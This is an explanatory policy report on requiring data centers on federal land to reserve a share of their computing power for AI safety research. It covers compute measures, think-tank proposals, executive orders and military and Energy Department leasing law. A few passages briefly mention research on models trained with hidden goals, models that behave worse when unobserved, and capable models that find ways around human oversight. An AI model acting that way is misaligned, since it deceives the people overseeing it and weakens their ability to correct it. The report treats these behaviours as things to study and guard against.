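# Reserving Data-Center Compute on Federal Land for AI Safety Research

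## What a compute set-aside is and why federal land comes into it

A compute set-aside is a requirement to reserve a stated share of a data center's computing power for a particular purpose. Here the purpose is AI safety research, meaning work intended to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The idea has come up in the United States because federal agencies have begun offering public land to private companies that build data centers for AI, and a landlord can attach conditions to a lease. The Air Force has offered about 3,100 acres at five bases on leases of up to 50 years, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*. The Army is offering land at nine installations, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers*. Some people would like the tenants to provide part of their computing power for safety research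 in return.

As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute, executive order or published lease appears to contain such a rule. The closest equivalents are a January 2025 executive order, which President Trump later revoked; Army leases of land in return for computing power; and 2026 proposals for company-wide minimum shares. According to the American Public Power Association, the executive order provided for safety and security evaluations of AI models developed on federal sites.

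### Chips, hours and megawatts

An AI data center is a large building, or a campus of them, full of chips called accelerators, which perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic. The rest of the site supplies electricity, removes heat, and links thousands of accelerators closely enough that they can share one job.

"Compute" is the usual word for this computing power, and there are several ways to measure it. The number of accelerators measures the installed hardware. Accelerator-hours measure use, with one accelerator-hour equal to one chip running for one hour. Megawatts measure the electricity the site can draw, and federal landlords tend to use them. For example, the Air Force Test Center's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* sets a target of 100 megawatts of compute capacity, which a developer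 may reach in phases.

Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 2 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt site then powers 50,000 accelerators, and a 10 percent set-aside is 10 megawatts, 5,000 accelerators, or about 44 million accelerator-hours a year if no chip ever sits idle. These amounts are equivalent when the site opens, but not ten years into a 50-year lease, because newer chips do more work per watt. By then, 5,000 accelerators of the original model would be much less valuable, while 10 percent of the megawatts would still be 10 percent of the site, provided somebody kept buying new chips to fill it.

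An AI company also needs these chips for everything else it does. Training a large model can occupy thousands of them for months. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model each time someone sends a request. Research also uses chips, for trial runs and tests that mostly never reach a product. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) treats compute as a fixed total, so any unit used for safety research is unavailable for serving customers or making the next model stronger.

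Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave an unusually detailed view of that sum when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, and at most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least $5.93 billion, about 66 percent, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026, based on best-effort labels. Assuming that week was typical and "research compute" means roughly the 66 percent, both of which are large assumptions, safety research used roughly 4 percent of the company's compute.

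### What counts as safety research, and how much compute it needs

Capability research is meant to make AI systems more powerful or more efficient. For example, a team might train two small models on different mixtures of text and code to see which one learns to program better. Safety research includes protecting against people who misuse a model that works as designed. For example, researchers might build a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a dangerous pathogen, then attack the filter to find its weaknesses.

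Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In one typical exercise, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and give it to colleagues who do not know the goal. If the colleagues' methods uncover it, that is some reason to trust those methods on a model whose goals nobody put there on purpose. Alignment research overlaps with commercial development, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. Any set-aside has to work despite this overlap.

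Safety research projects vary enormously in how much compute they need. Theoretical work needs almost none. Designing a test, or examining how a small model stores a fact, may need a handful of accelerators for a few days. The hidden-goal exercise takes little compute on a small model but a lot on one of the largest, because researchers must spread the model over many accelerators and train it further. Tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) also take a lot of compute, since a rare failure shows up only over thousands of repetitions. Questions about how training shapes a model's behavior probably need the most, because answering them properly requires training the same model several times and changing one ingredient each time.

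A set-aside would therefore help some safety researchers much more than others. Outside researchers sometimes need access to models rather than more chips. A university group with 5,000 free accelerators can study models whose developers have published them, but it cannot study a company's best unreleased model unless the company grants access.

Gan's model assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory can get it by, for instance, watching the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the compute given to it, so doubling safety compute raises total learning by only about a fifth. Gan did not measure these proportions, but it is hard to doubt that returns diminish in some way, and this affects the value of reserving a fixed percentage of compute.

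### How a set-aside would pass from landlord to laboratory

A compute set-aside on federal land involves four parties. A federal agency owns or manages the land: the Army, the Air Force, the Energy Department, or the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the public land in the West. A developer leases the land and builds the data center. An AI company trains or runs models there, either on its own chips or as the developer's customer. The researchers who do the safety work may be employees of the AI company or outsiders at universities, nonprofit institutes and government laboratories.

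The developer often will not be a famous AI company. The first data center proposed on federal public land, Townsite, near Boulder City, Nevada, comes from an affiliate of an energy-focused hedge fund in Houston, according to KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules*. The Air Force looks for bidders with financial backing and a record of building data centers, and such a company may never have employed a safety researcher.

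In a hypothetical case, the Air Force leases a site to a developer, with a clause that reserves 10 percent of a 100-megawatt data center for safety research. The developer rents the whole building to an AI company and copies the clause into that contract, because otherwise it would owe the government computing capacity it no longer controls. The AI company fills the building with 50,000 accelerators and reserves 5,000 for approved projects. A university group applies, wins 2 million accelerator-hours, and uses them to train one model ten times with small changes to its training data. At the end of the year, the AI company reports the hours to the developer, which reports them to the Air Force.

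The duty to reserve compute can be lost at each handover. If the clause specifies only megawatts and the developer owns no chips, the developer could honor the lease by providing 10 megawatts of powered, cooled, empty floor space. Unless the lease also specifies who must buy the accelerators for the reserved part, the developer and the AI company will each expect the other to do it.

The public benefit of a set-aside also depends on which researchers may use it. If the AI company's own staff may use the reserved share, the company can satisfy the clause with work it was going to do anyway. The benefit comes from additionality, the amount of safety research that happens only because of the requirement. Suppose the company has 1,000 megawatts across many sites and already devotes 4 percent of it, 40 megawatts, to safety, and it must provide 10 megawatts at the federal site. It can move a quarter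 of its existing safety work to the Air Force base and report full compliance without adding any research.

### Other ways to get the same compute

A compute floor would prevent that maneuver. It requires a company to devote a minimum share of all its compute, wherever it is located, to a stated use. A 10 percent floor on the company just described would mean 100 megawatts for safety research, 60 more than before, and the company could not reduce that amount by moving work between sites. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of this kind in August 2026, for customers and for transparent safety research, as Gan recounts. Because a floor also binds companies that have never asked the government for land, an agency could not create one with a lease clause on a single site.

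The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has suggested a looser plan that would give companies incentives to shift resources out of dangerous activities once automated AI research passed a defined risk threshold. Those resources would go either into wider use of AI or into making further automation safer. A site set-aside would instead apply from the first day, whether or not the risks had grown.

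The government could also buy the computer itself. The Energy Department's national laboratories already run supercomputers that scientists apply to use, and a publicly owned computer for safety research could work in much the same way. No tenant could fill it by relabeling its own projects as safety research, and the agency in charge could decide who gets time. But Congress would have to pay for the chips and for their replacements every few years. A set-aside on leased land is attractive largely because its cost does not appear in a federal budget. That cost still falls on the developer, on the AI company, or on the Treasury through lower rent.

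### Why companies might do too little

The argument for requiring a compute set-aside is that safety research can benefit others more than the company that pays for it. For example, an experiment might need $10 million of compute and yield a better way to detect hidden goals in AI models. The company that runs it avoids perhaps $4 million in expected losses, while its competitors and the public, who can use the method once it is known, avoid $100 million. The experiment is worth doing, but a company that counts only its own gains will not do it. Economists call this underinvestment, and it is a common reason for governments to support basic science.

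Competition makes it worse. Gan cites economic models of AI races in which developers neglect safety because time and compute spent on it help a rival get ahead. Safety research also competes with customers for compute. Anthropic told investors that demand for its services exceeds the compute it has, and it took in $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 against $2.38 billion in serving costs, or nearly $7 for every dollar spent on serving. An additional dollar of compute would presumably earn less than that average, but a research manager's request for more chips for safety would still be expensive to grant.

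This does not show that companies do no safety research, or that a particular percentage is right. AI companies have selfish reasons to prevent failures that customers notice, and Anthropic says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace. Underinvestment is probably worst in work that protects everyone but improves no particular product, though no one has measured the shortfall. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord on monitoring and auditing their models, but as Gan points out, it reserves no compute for safety research.

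Federal land gives the government something to bargain with. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) describes a private industry held up by strained electricity grids and slow permits, and presents competitive leasing as a way to steer projects toward the public interest. The AI Now Institute is far more critical of the industry, and its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for firmer conditions, but it also presents such development as a chance to fund research that "profit-driven incentives" have pushed aside. Neither paper proposes a set-aside for safety research, but both share its premise that the government can require companies to give something in return for using public land.

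Timing is another reason to reserve the compute in the lease. AI companies book much of their computing capacity years in advance (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). If a share is reserved before construction, everyone can factor it into their prices from the start. Reserving the same share in a running data center would mean taking it from customers or from research already under way.

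### Whether land is worth enough

The main objection is that land may give the government too little bargaining power, because it is a small part of what a data center costs. Suppose a site covers 200 acres worth $50,000 each, or $10 million in all. The Air Force wants projects worth more than $500 million, so a 10 percent set-aside would cost at least $50 million before electricity, and free land would cover at most a fifth of that. The Air Force also cannot give the land away, because federal law requires bidders to offer at least fair market value, Breaking Defense reported. A tenant already paying full price for the land will see a set-aside as an extra charge unless the agency accepts the compute as part of the rent.

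The main things the government can offer are therefore speed and permission, but the evidence on these is mixed. Local resistance has made private sites harder to get. Voters backed restrictions on data centers or rejected measures favoring them in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the 2026 midterm elections, according to an opinion column, KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026). Federal land is generally exempt from local zoning, and developers have proposed at least 17 data center campuses on it in six Western states, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*.

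But projects on federal land can still face opposition. At Townsite, residents and an environmental group challenged the Bureau of Land Management's approval. An Interior Department appeals board halted it, and the bureau withdrew it for further review. Federal agreements also come with filings and certifications that create a "broader risk environment" for developers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's guide *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026).

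Power is the harder problem. RAND, a research organization, evaluated 31 federal and private candidate sites and found that nearly all the military and Energy Department sites lack the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data center, which is ten times the Air Force's minimum. At that scale, the energy infrastructure costs about as much as building the data center. The Army makes its tenants pay for that infrastructure. They must supply their own electricity, restore it within an hour of a grid failure and keep it going for 14 days.

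A developer with a private site and a grid connection has little reason to accept a 10 percent set-aside. A developer whose project was voted down by a county might accept one in return for a site on a military base with a gas pipeline and a transmission line at the fence. The more developers there are in the second position, the larger the share an agency could require without losing its bidders.

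## Policy documents: who has proposed linking federal support to safety work

Since 2023, several think tanks and one software company have published plans for what a government should ask of AI companies in return for land, permits or money, or how it should use its own computers. Most propose better security, public ownership or joint research. Only one proposes setting aside a share of a private data center's compute for alignment research, and it covers the idea in one sentence.

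### A share of compute for alignment research

The proposal comes from Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) suggested that high-performance computing on federal land, or otherwise federally funded, should have to "allocate a percentage of compute resources to capability-friendly alignment R&D." He does not specify the percentage, who would use the compute, or which agency would manage it, and AE Studio does not appear to have published a more detailed version. The AI Futures Project has proposed numerical compute floors, and a group of AI scientists has called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, but neither tied its numbers to public land.

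Rosenblatt argues that alignment research pays for itself because alignment methods often make models better. Policymakers, he writes, associate the word "safety" with paperwork and lost market share. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Researchers developed it to make models less toxic, and the major AI companies now use it because it makes their products more capable and pleasant to talk to. He also lists ten recent papers, including one in which researchers trained models to criticize wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones, and got better mathematical reasoning from about 50,000 examples and an hour of training.

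This makes the proposal easier to win support for but makes additionality harder to achieve. Under Rosenblatt's wording, an AI company could probably count its ordinary training with human feedback toward the percentage. Three of his ten papers report better performance at mathematics, and many people would call that capability research. The term "capability-friendly" also seems to exclude work that improves no particular product, which is the work companies are most likely to neglect.

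Some ideas might pay off, but nobody has tried them because they are unfashionable. Rosenblatt wants the government to support such research the way DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-shot projects, has backed risky bets elsewhere, expecting most of it to fail. A reserved share of compute open to outsiders with odd ideas would add research that companies are not doing, but his sentence about federal land does not limit the share to such outsiders.

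A companion essay, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, makes the same proposal, but its analogy is the falling price of solar power rather than Rosenblatt's F-16 fighter. In a footnote that Rosenblatt's version lacks, the essay concedes that methods like these are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may find more ways around human oversight. A commenter asked whether the government could tell real safety work from capability work that a company had relabeled to collect a subsidy. The essay does not address this problem, which a set-aside would face every year.

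A more practical difficulty is that a 10 percent set-aside at a 100-megawatt site comes to roughly 5,000 accelerators, and few outside groups could keep that many busy. Another of Rosenblatt's suggestions might solve this. He wants large numbers of AI agents to do alignment research, and they could use almost any amount of compute. He thinks this would be worthwhile even if only about 1 percent of their output is remotely useful, though people would still have to find that 1 percent. He does not connect the two ideas.

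### Fast permits in return for security

Rosenblatt presents his requirement as a follow-up to proposals for "special compute zones," presumably those of the Institute for Progress (IFP). There, federal agencies would help companies build clusters, groups of linked computers that can train one model together. Each cluster would be at least 5 gigawatts, fifty times the Air Force's 100-megawatt target. A zone could include federal land or the sites of retiring coal plants, which already have much of the electrical infrastructure.

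The government would speed up environmental review and help finance new kinds of power plant. It would also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it move chosen orders to the front of a supplier's queue, to get developers gas turbines and transformers. In return, the companies would have to protect their models well enough to keep out hackers working for a foreign state. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist, IFP's director of emerging technology, adds that federal loans would carry security conditions, that a federal team would test the data centers by trying to break into them, and that the government would run background checks on people with access to sensitive hardware. The plan does not reserve compute for safety researchers or anyone else.

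IFP applies the underinvestment argument to security, saying that a company that spends enough to keep out the best Chinese state hackers may fall behind a competitor that does not. If every company that wants power quickly has to meet the same standard, none falls behind the others by meeting it. This approach works only if most of the competitors want to build in the zones, and a set-aside has the same weakness.

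IFP's figures also help explain why companies might agree. In 2024, building a data center with Nvidia's H100 cost about $45,000 per chip, or roughly $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity came to only about 5 percent of that amount. Paying more for power therefore hurts a company much less than waiting for it, and IFP considers faster access to energy the most valuable thing the government can offer.

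By the same figures, a tenant that gave up one chip in ten would lose about $1,125 a year for every chip on the site, twice what it would spend on electricity. Cheap power could not make up for that loss, but opening a year earlier might.

Security is also easier to require than safety research. A federal team can test a data center's defenses by attacking them, but there is no comparable test of whether a year of research has made AI less dangerous. Tenants also have some reason to do security well, because it protects their own property. IFP thought that even the January 2025 executive order, which contained a version of this bargain, set its security requirements too low.

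The Foundation for American Innovation made a similar proposal in its 2024 memo on federal lands. The memo recommends competitive leasing, incentives tied to performance, and stricter security than an ordinary data center needs, using the leasing of public land for renewable energy as a model. An agency could add a set-aside to competitive leasing by giving bidders credit for the research compute they offer, instead of requiring the same percentage from everyone. Companies with spare capacity would offer more, and the agency would learn what the land is worth to bidders, but there is a risk that no bidder would offer any compute.

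### Publicly owned computers

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes instead that the government build and own data centers with no connection to outside networks, possibly under the Energy Department. The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cooperate on safety and alignment research and to train their riskiest models in those facilities. Low-risk work, including nearly all existing products, could continue as before. Companies developing models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest on the market, would disclose their plans confidentially and accept outside audits.

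Part of this compute would go to academics and other outside scientists who study how large models work internally. The think tank argues that few researchers have unrestricted access to large models, and fewer still have the computing power to test them thoroughly. It gives a good example of work that the market neglects. Some models might be much easier to understand if developers accepted worse performance, but private companies are not eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training an inferior model. Such a project would not really be "capability-friendly," and it is a better argument for public support than most of Rosenblatt's examples.

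More contentiously, the government would train models far more powerful than companies could yet afford, including some that might be dangerous, to discover their dangers early. Many people would call this capability research at public expense. The author admits that it might produce a superintelligence sooner, but would rather take that risk under controlled conditions than wait for a company to take it. The plan has also become more expensive. GPT-4 had cost at most an estimated $200 million to train, so several billion dollars looked like plenty in 2023. Anthropic alone now spends more than that on compute and infrastructure in half a year.

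In *Advanced AI* (2024), Daan Juijn of the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, made a cheaper proposal for Europe, based on supercomputers the European Union already owns through a joint program called EuroHPC. He proposed using them for safety research and for large specialized models for problems such as vaccine development. The EU was preparing to let European companies train general-purpose models on them, which Juijn argued was a race Europe could not win. The eight machines had about 32,000 AI chips in total, mostly of an older generation, while Microsoft reportedly wanted 1.8 million by the end of that year.

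His reason is that safety research often needs a lot of compute, but less than training a competitive model from scratch, so a public computer that is too small for training such a model may be large enough for safety research. He estimated that about 2 percent of AI research dealt with safety, and that moving EuroHPC's resources to subjects such as interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluation would probably double the number of projects. He does not show how he arrived at that estimate. For comparison, six or seven federal sites with 5,000 reserved accelerators each would have as many chips as all of EuroHPC had then.

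Juijn also cited a rough estimate that only about 300 people were working on technical AI safety. If so, doubling the number of projects would have required many more researchers as well as more chips. He did not ask private companies for compute, but some of the research would depend on those companies letting outsiders examine unpublished models.

The AI Now Institute would prefer that the government make no deal with private AI developers. Its *No Private Data Centers on Federal Land* calls for a ban on leasing public land to them, including land for their power plants and pipelines. Its reason, given in *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*, is that the AI boom has brought no clear public benefit and nobody has worked out how to supply the data centers reliably. Reserving compute for safety research would be one way to provide a public benefit, but it would not address the supply of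 water or power.

If Congress will not pass a ban, the AI Now Institute proposes that public research institutions own and run every data center on federal land. This would in effect reserve all of the compute for public research, the largest share in any of these documents, but the institute does not name safety research as a purpose. It wants the compute used to develop alternatives to ever larger models and for other science that needs big computers. Safety research on small, understandable models would fit those purposes well, but experiments on the largest models might not. The rules would also exclude work for the defense industry, which would be awkward for a data center on an Air Force base.

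AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* has an enforcement scheme that is more useful for a set-aside. Its conditions would apply to every form of federal help, including faster permits. A company that broke its promises would automatically have to return a proportional part of the help, and repeated failures would end the support and bar the company from getting more. Officials would have to check compliance against independent records, such as audited utility bills, rather than rely on the company's word. A set-aside that relied on an AI company's own count of its research hours would not meet this requirement. The conditions concern wages, energy, executive pay, local approval and disclosure, and none reserves compute.

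### What companies and think tanks told the Energy Department

In April 2025, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) invited comments on 16 sites, most of them national laboratories. The department asked whether a developer could share computing resources, or give compute credits, to researchers from the department or local universities. It also wrote that in-kind contributions might count as part of a tenant's costs, so a developer could reasonably hope to pay partly in compute. The department did not commit to any such arrangement. Its question covers research of any kind, so a physicist at a national laboratory would have as good a claim to the credits as an AI safety researcher.

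Industry groups mostly wrote about topics other than linking federal support to safety work. The Data Center Coalition's *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) asks for 99-year leases, or renewals without competition if the law does not allow terms that long. It also asks for fast permits and help with power, because a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build while new power infrastructure takes three to five years. The coalition answered the department's questions by category but skipped the collaboration category, which includes the question about sharing compute.

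The coalition reports that data centers typically replace their computer equipment every three to five years, so a set-aside in a 50-year lease would have to cover ten or more generations of chips. When the department asked whether data centers could adjust their operations to get a grid connection sooner, the coalition favored voluntary programs that reward participation, and its members would probably take the same view of sharing compute.

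INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association whose members build fiber networks and cloud services, asked for leases of at least 50 years if the government would not sell the land. It also asked the government to promise never to take the property back through eminent domain, its power to seize private property for public use. One member had encountered a clause allowing this in a deal involving the Federal Aviation Administration, and argued that no lender would finance a project the government could reclaim. The clause was removed after long negotiations.

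A compute set-aside is a much smaller claim on a tenant's property, but lenders would study it in the same way. They would want to know whether an agency could later raise the percentage or cancel the lease over a dispute about what counts as safety research. INCOMPAS also cites a complaint by Zayo, a fiber company, that local and state governments charge high fees and impose "ambiguous in-kind contribution requirements" for access to public land. A set-aside with no stated percentage or user would invite the same complaint. In answer to one of the questions on collaboration, INCOMPAS welcomed joint research that leads to faster and more efficient construction, but it did not offer compute.

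OpenAI (2025) described its existing partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory and wrote that placing its supercomputers near the national laboratories could expand such work. The company wanted predictable leases, quick permits, tax incentives and competitive electricity rates. It did not commit to building on public land even under those conditions, because it first needed to determine whether doing so would speed up its projects. Anthropic, which has emphasized safety more than most of its competitors, also published a report on AI infrastructure, arguing that the executive branch could speed up construction without new powers from Congress.

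Think tanks were just as divided over what the government and companies should provide each other. In one comment, *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, recommends that the department give private companies access to its laboratories' data and computing resources to speed up American AI. This is the reverse of a set-aside, in which companies would give up computing resources. A second FDD comment with the same title comes closer to safety research. It calls for national facilities where specialists would attack AI systems used in infrastructure to find their weaknesses, and for the department's solicitations to require records of how developers built and retrained their models. The government would set up the test facilities itself, so tenants would not have to give up any chips. RAND's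 *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025) covers several of the department's categories but leaves out the one on collaboration.

C3 News Magazine describes the bluntest objection to extra conditions, a response arguing that the government should judge projects on federal land mainly by "speed-to-power," the time from first approval to full operation, and treat other priorities as secondary. A set-aside need not delay construction, because it applies to how the chips are used once they are running. But negotiating one takes time, and a clause that deterred lenders would seriously delay the project.

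None of the comments submitted to the Energy Department appears to propose reserving a share of compute for safety research. The White House also collected comments in 2025 for a national AI plan, and some of those may contain such a proposal. Industry's silence is weak evidence that companies would refuse. The department asked whether sharing was possible, and companies that hoped to lease the land had little reason to propose giving up compute. They may still accept such a term in a negotiation.

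### The proposals side by side

Of the proposals here, only Rosenblatt's would reserve part of a private company's compute for safety work. The other plans that provide more compute for research rely on publicly owned computers.

| Source | What the government would give | What it would ask for | Compute for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt | Federal land or funding | A percentage of compute for "capability-friendly" alignment research | Yes, with no figure, user or manager |
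| IFP | Fast permits, priority for equipment, finance for power plants | Security against state-backed hackers | None |
| Foundation for American Innovation, 2024 | Competitive leases and performance incentives | Strict security and other public goals | None in the summary |
| Foundation for American Innovation, 2023 | Secure data centers that the government owns | Compulsory cooperation on safety research | Public machines for companies and outside scientists, no figure |
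| Juijn | Time on European public supercomputers | No compute from private companies | Public machines, no figure |
| AI Now Institute, conditions on federal land | Land for public research institutions | Public ownership, renewable energy, monthly reports | All compute for public research, with no mention of safety |
| AI Now Institute, conditions on all federal support | Existing subsidies and permits | Labor, energy and disclosure rules, with repayment for breaches | None |
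| AI Now Institute, ban | No land for private developers | Not applicable | None |
| Department of Energy | Long leases or easements | Information on whether developers could share compute | A question about researchers in any field |
| Data Center Coalition | 99-year leases, fast permits, help with power | No research condition | None |
| INCOMPAS | Leases of 50 years or more, fast permits, no seizure of property | Joint research on building infrastructure | None |
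| OpenAI | Predictable leases, fast permits, tax incentives | Collaboration with national laboratories | None in its summary |
| FDD, first comment | Access to the national laboratories' data and computers | No research condition | None |
| FDD, second comment | Sites and national testing facilities | Secure design and records of how developers built their models | None |

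## Legal texts: what a federal landlord may ask of a tenant

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, required tenants on federal land to cooperate with government safety researchers and to make plans for sharing spare compute. The order was still in force when the Energy Department asked companies about sharing compute that April. President Trump revoked it in July, but agencies still have the leasing powers behind it because those powers come from Congress. An agency that wanted a set-aside today would have to rely on them.

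### What Biden's order required of tenants

The order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites for "frontier" data centers, those able to train a model about as powerful as the best in existence. The departments would choose developers by competition and write ten terms into the leases, as far as existing law allowed.

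One of those terms came close to safety research. It required any company owning or operating a frontier data center on the land to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The memorandum was meant to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models that companies developed, ran or stored at the site, to assess risks to national security or other significant risks. If a tenant had trained a new model on an Air Force base, the institute could have studied whether the model helped people attack computer networks, or whether it behaved worse when it seemed to be unobserved.

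A tenant could have met this term without reserving any chips. The order did not specify an amount of compute or give university researchers a right to take part. It covered the assessment of particular models, whereas much alignment research looks for better ways to train models in general. The company that signed also might not have controlled the models. A developer that rents its building to an AI company cannot open that company's models to testing unless the rental contract allows it.

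Another term, which dealt with compute but not with safety, required owners and operators to develop plans to offer computing resources to startups and small firms for commercial use, on nondiscriminatory terms. The plans covered only compute left over from frontier training and not allocated under another provision. On a 100-megawatt site where training took 95 megawatts, at most 5 megawatts would have been available, and a tenant that trained models around the clock on every chip would have had nothing to share. The order set no minimum and no discount. To turn these two terms into a set-aside, a drafter would have needed to direct the compute in the second term to the purpose of the first and add a percentage.

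The order was much more exact about electricity. It required tenants to obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, from sources that could deliver it to the site. Checking this would have taken detailed metering, so the government was willing to impose a measurable duty on tenants when it cared enough about the subject.

Tenants also had to follow federal standards for protecting their buildings, equipment and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. They had to disclose their investors, offer the government access to models for national security work at market rates or better, and pay all project costs, including fair market value for the land. Applicants had to submit plans on labor standards such as prevailing wages, which the departments would consider when choosing winners, but the list of lease terms did not include labor standards.

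The selection criteria ended with a general category for other national security or public interest considerations. An agency could have used it to favor a bidder that offered compute for safety research, though the order contained no instruction to do so.

### What Trump's order changed

The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Executive Order 14318, revoked Biden's order in a single sentence on 23 July 2025, 190 days after it was issued. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by saying that the old order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements." The revocation also eliminated the research memorandum and the plan for spare compute, though neither concerned DEI or climate.

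The new order helps "qualifying projects," which include data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or whose sponsors have committed at least $500 million. The Commerce Department is to start a program to support them financially, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy their output. The order also speeds up environmental review. The Interior and Energy Departments are to offer sites after consulting industry, and the Defense Department is to lease land competitively.

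The order contains no term on compute or safety research, but it doesn't prohibit one. An agency could add such a term under its own leasing powers. However, the order directs the Defense Department to lease land in support of its "energy, workforce, and mission needs," so while that instruction stands, the Army would do better to describe a set-aside as a way to make military AI reliable than as a service to the public.

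The government could also attach conditions to financial support, such as a loan. The order presumes that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost gives the government too little control to trigger environmental review. But if a loan came with a claim on a tenth of the chips, opponents of the project could argue that the government had enough control to require a review. Developers would probably dislike the risk of delay more than the condition.

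### The leasing statutes

The Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property and to make rules for it. The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly, describing Congress's power over public land as "without limitations" in *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976), which upheld a law protecting wild horses. Congress could therefore require a set-aside in every data-center lease on federal land, subject to constitutional rights such as free speech. It would use the same power to attach the enforceable conditions that the AI Now Institute urges for such leases. An agency has only the part of this power that Congress has delegated to it by statute.

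The U.S. Code's *Lease of buildings* requires agencies to lease federal property for money only and to send the rent to the Treasury, unless another law specifically provides otherwise. A tenant therefore cannot ordinarily pay rent by repairing the roof or lending out chips.

Military land has its own leasing law, section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Leases*. It is the basis for enhanced use leases, which are long leases of land that the military wants to keep but does not currently need. The secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force may set any terms he or she considers good for national defense or the public interest. The rent must be at least fair market value, but the tenant may pay it in goods or services.

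The Energy Department has at least two leasing powers. The first, in the U.S. Code's *Contracts, leases, etc., with public agencies and private organizations and persons*, covers land the department does not need at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring. It allows rent below market value, in cash or in kind. A working national laboratory might not qualify, and most of the 16 sites the department asked about in 2025 are national laboratories. The second power is older and lets the department "sell, lease, grant, and dispose of" property, according to OpenJurist's copy of the Atomic Energy Act. Perkins Coie treats both laws as the basis for data-center leases. But the older provision does not mention payment in kind, so the money-only rule would presumably apply to leases made under it alone.

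| | Military land | Energy Department land at closing or reconfigured facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for lease terms | National defense or the public interest | National security or the public interest |
| Length | Five years, or longer if the secretary finds a reason | Ten years, with a longer renewal option if the secretary finds a reason |
| Minimum rent | Fair market value | May be below fair market value |
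| Payment in kind | A list that includes facilities, utilities and other services | Permitted, with protection and maintenance of the property as examples |
| Use of cash rent | Mainly military buildings, land and utilities, as Congress appropriates | Lease administration, upkeep and environmental restoration, as Congress appropriates |

A separate public-lands law governs land managed by the Bureau of Land Management, including the site of the Townsite project in Nevada. Unless that law specifically allows payment in compute, the bureau would have to charge rent in money, though it might still be able to require a set-aside as a separate condition.

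### Taking rent in compute

The Army can probably accept compute as rent. The in-kind payments the military may accept include facilities for the secretary's use and other services "relating to activities that will occur on the leased property," if the secretary considers them appropriate. Running computations is the main activity in a data center. The Army is also already leasing land in return for computing power.

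The list does not mention computing by name, but payments in kind "may include" the items on it, wording that usually introduces examples, and the secretary has wide discretion over what counts as a suitable service. Congress widened the list in December 2024 by adding new industrial equipment and "industrial process optimization," according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Leases*. The notes list no later change in a copy from June 2026. An opponent could argue that Congress would have added compute if it had wanted to.

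However, the tenant has to provide the compute itself rather than money to buy it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on whether agencies have spent money lawfully, examined an Army lease at Picatinny Arsenal. The Army had told its tenant to pay rent into an escrow account, then used the account to pay a contractor for services. GAO concluded that the money was cash rent, which belonged in a special Treasury account, and that the Army had unlawfully added to the budget Congress gave it.

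A tenant therefore could not put its rent into a safety research fund that buys time from a cloud company. Nor could the Army collect the rent and then spend it on such research. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, money in the special account can be spent only on buildings, repairs, utilities and leasing costs, and at least half must stay available for the base where the leased land is. Payment in kind is the only practical way to get compute in exchange for land under current law.

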